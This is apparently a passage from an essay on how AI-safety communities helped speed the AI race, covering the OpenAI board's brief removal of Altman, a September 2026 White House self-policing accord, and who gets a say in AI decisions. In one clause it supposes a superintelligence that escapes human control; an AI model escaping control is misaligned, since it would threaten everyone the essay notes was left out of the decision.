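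The usual defence, that somebody else would have built the same systems, is a strong one. Google researchers with no particular connection to AI safety invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Meta and several Chinese companies have also built powerful models. Somebody would very probably have tried eventually, even without Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

But the defence has to address when the systems arrived as well as whether they would have arrived. Google had a conversational model in 2021 but kept it from the public, and hurried out a rival only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody knows how many years this brought the race forward, but if safety depends on solving certain problems before the machines become too powerful, even two or three could do great harm.

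The defence is also partly circular. OpenAI's founders justified joining the race by pointing to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders could point to OpenAI. But people worried about AI had helped to create both DeepMind and OpenAI. New Humanist finds it convenient that these companies all think safety requires them to build AI themselves. Founders may sincerely believe this, but because the belief is convenient for them, they should want an outsider to check their reasoning.

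Cremer and Kemp trace such reasoning to technological determinism, the assumption that nobody can stop a useful technology. As an exception, they cite a 1970s treaty that banned the military use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed research on it. The treaty is a weak guide to AI, though, because no company stood to earn billions from weather modification.

A better defence of joining is that cautious people inside a company can steer it. OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, tested this in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out when employees and investors wanted him to stay. Insiders may have more success with less public decisions, such as which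 tests a model must pass, but Open Philanthropy's board seat gave it much less control than its supporters might have hoped.

### Who was represented in September 2026

In September 2026 Josh Marshall, the political journalist who founded Talking Points Memo, tried to understand why effective altruists, Rationalists and longtermists kept appearing in news about AI. He noted on the site that Jacob Coxon, whose public warning had set off that month's alarm, had spent formative years among London Rationalists. Marshall thinks the popular versions of these philosophies mix absurd and nonsensical ideas, and the number of doomers who hold them gives him pause. He adds that AI might be dangerous anyway.

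His caution is sensible. If ten alarmed researchers learned the argument from the same website, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to ten. But some of the best-known warnings come from people outside those communities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks for decades before they began to fear them. Marshall also observes, in another Talking Points Memo article, that the same communities are everywhere among AI developers as well as among the people warning about AI. We therefore can't infer from membership which side of the argument someone will take, let alone which side is right.

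On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

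By Cremer and Kemp's standard, this was a very small group. American voters had elected one of the signatories, but nobody had elected the executives. The workers who train the models, the people who live beside the data centres and all other governments were absent. The 96% or so of the world's population who live outside the United States had no say, though an ASI that escaped control would threaten them just as much.

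Longtermists don't deserve most of the blame for how few people make these decisions. Trump and the head of Nvidia had a say because one governs the country where the leading companies are based and the other sells those companies their chips, not because of Bostrom's papers or Open Philanthropy's grants. Replacing every existential-risk researcher with a randomly chosen citizen would make the advice more representative, but the same few people could still ignore it.
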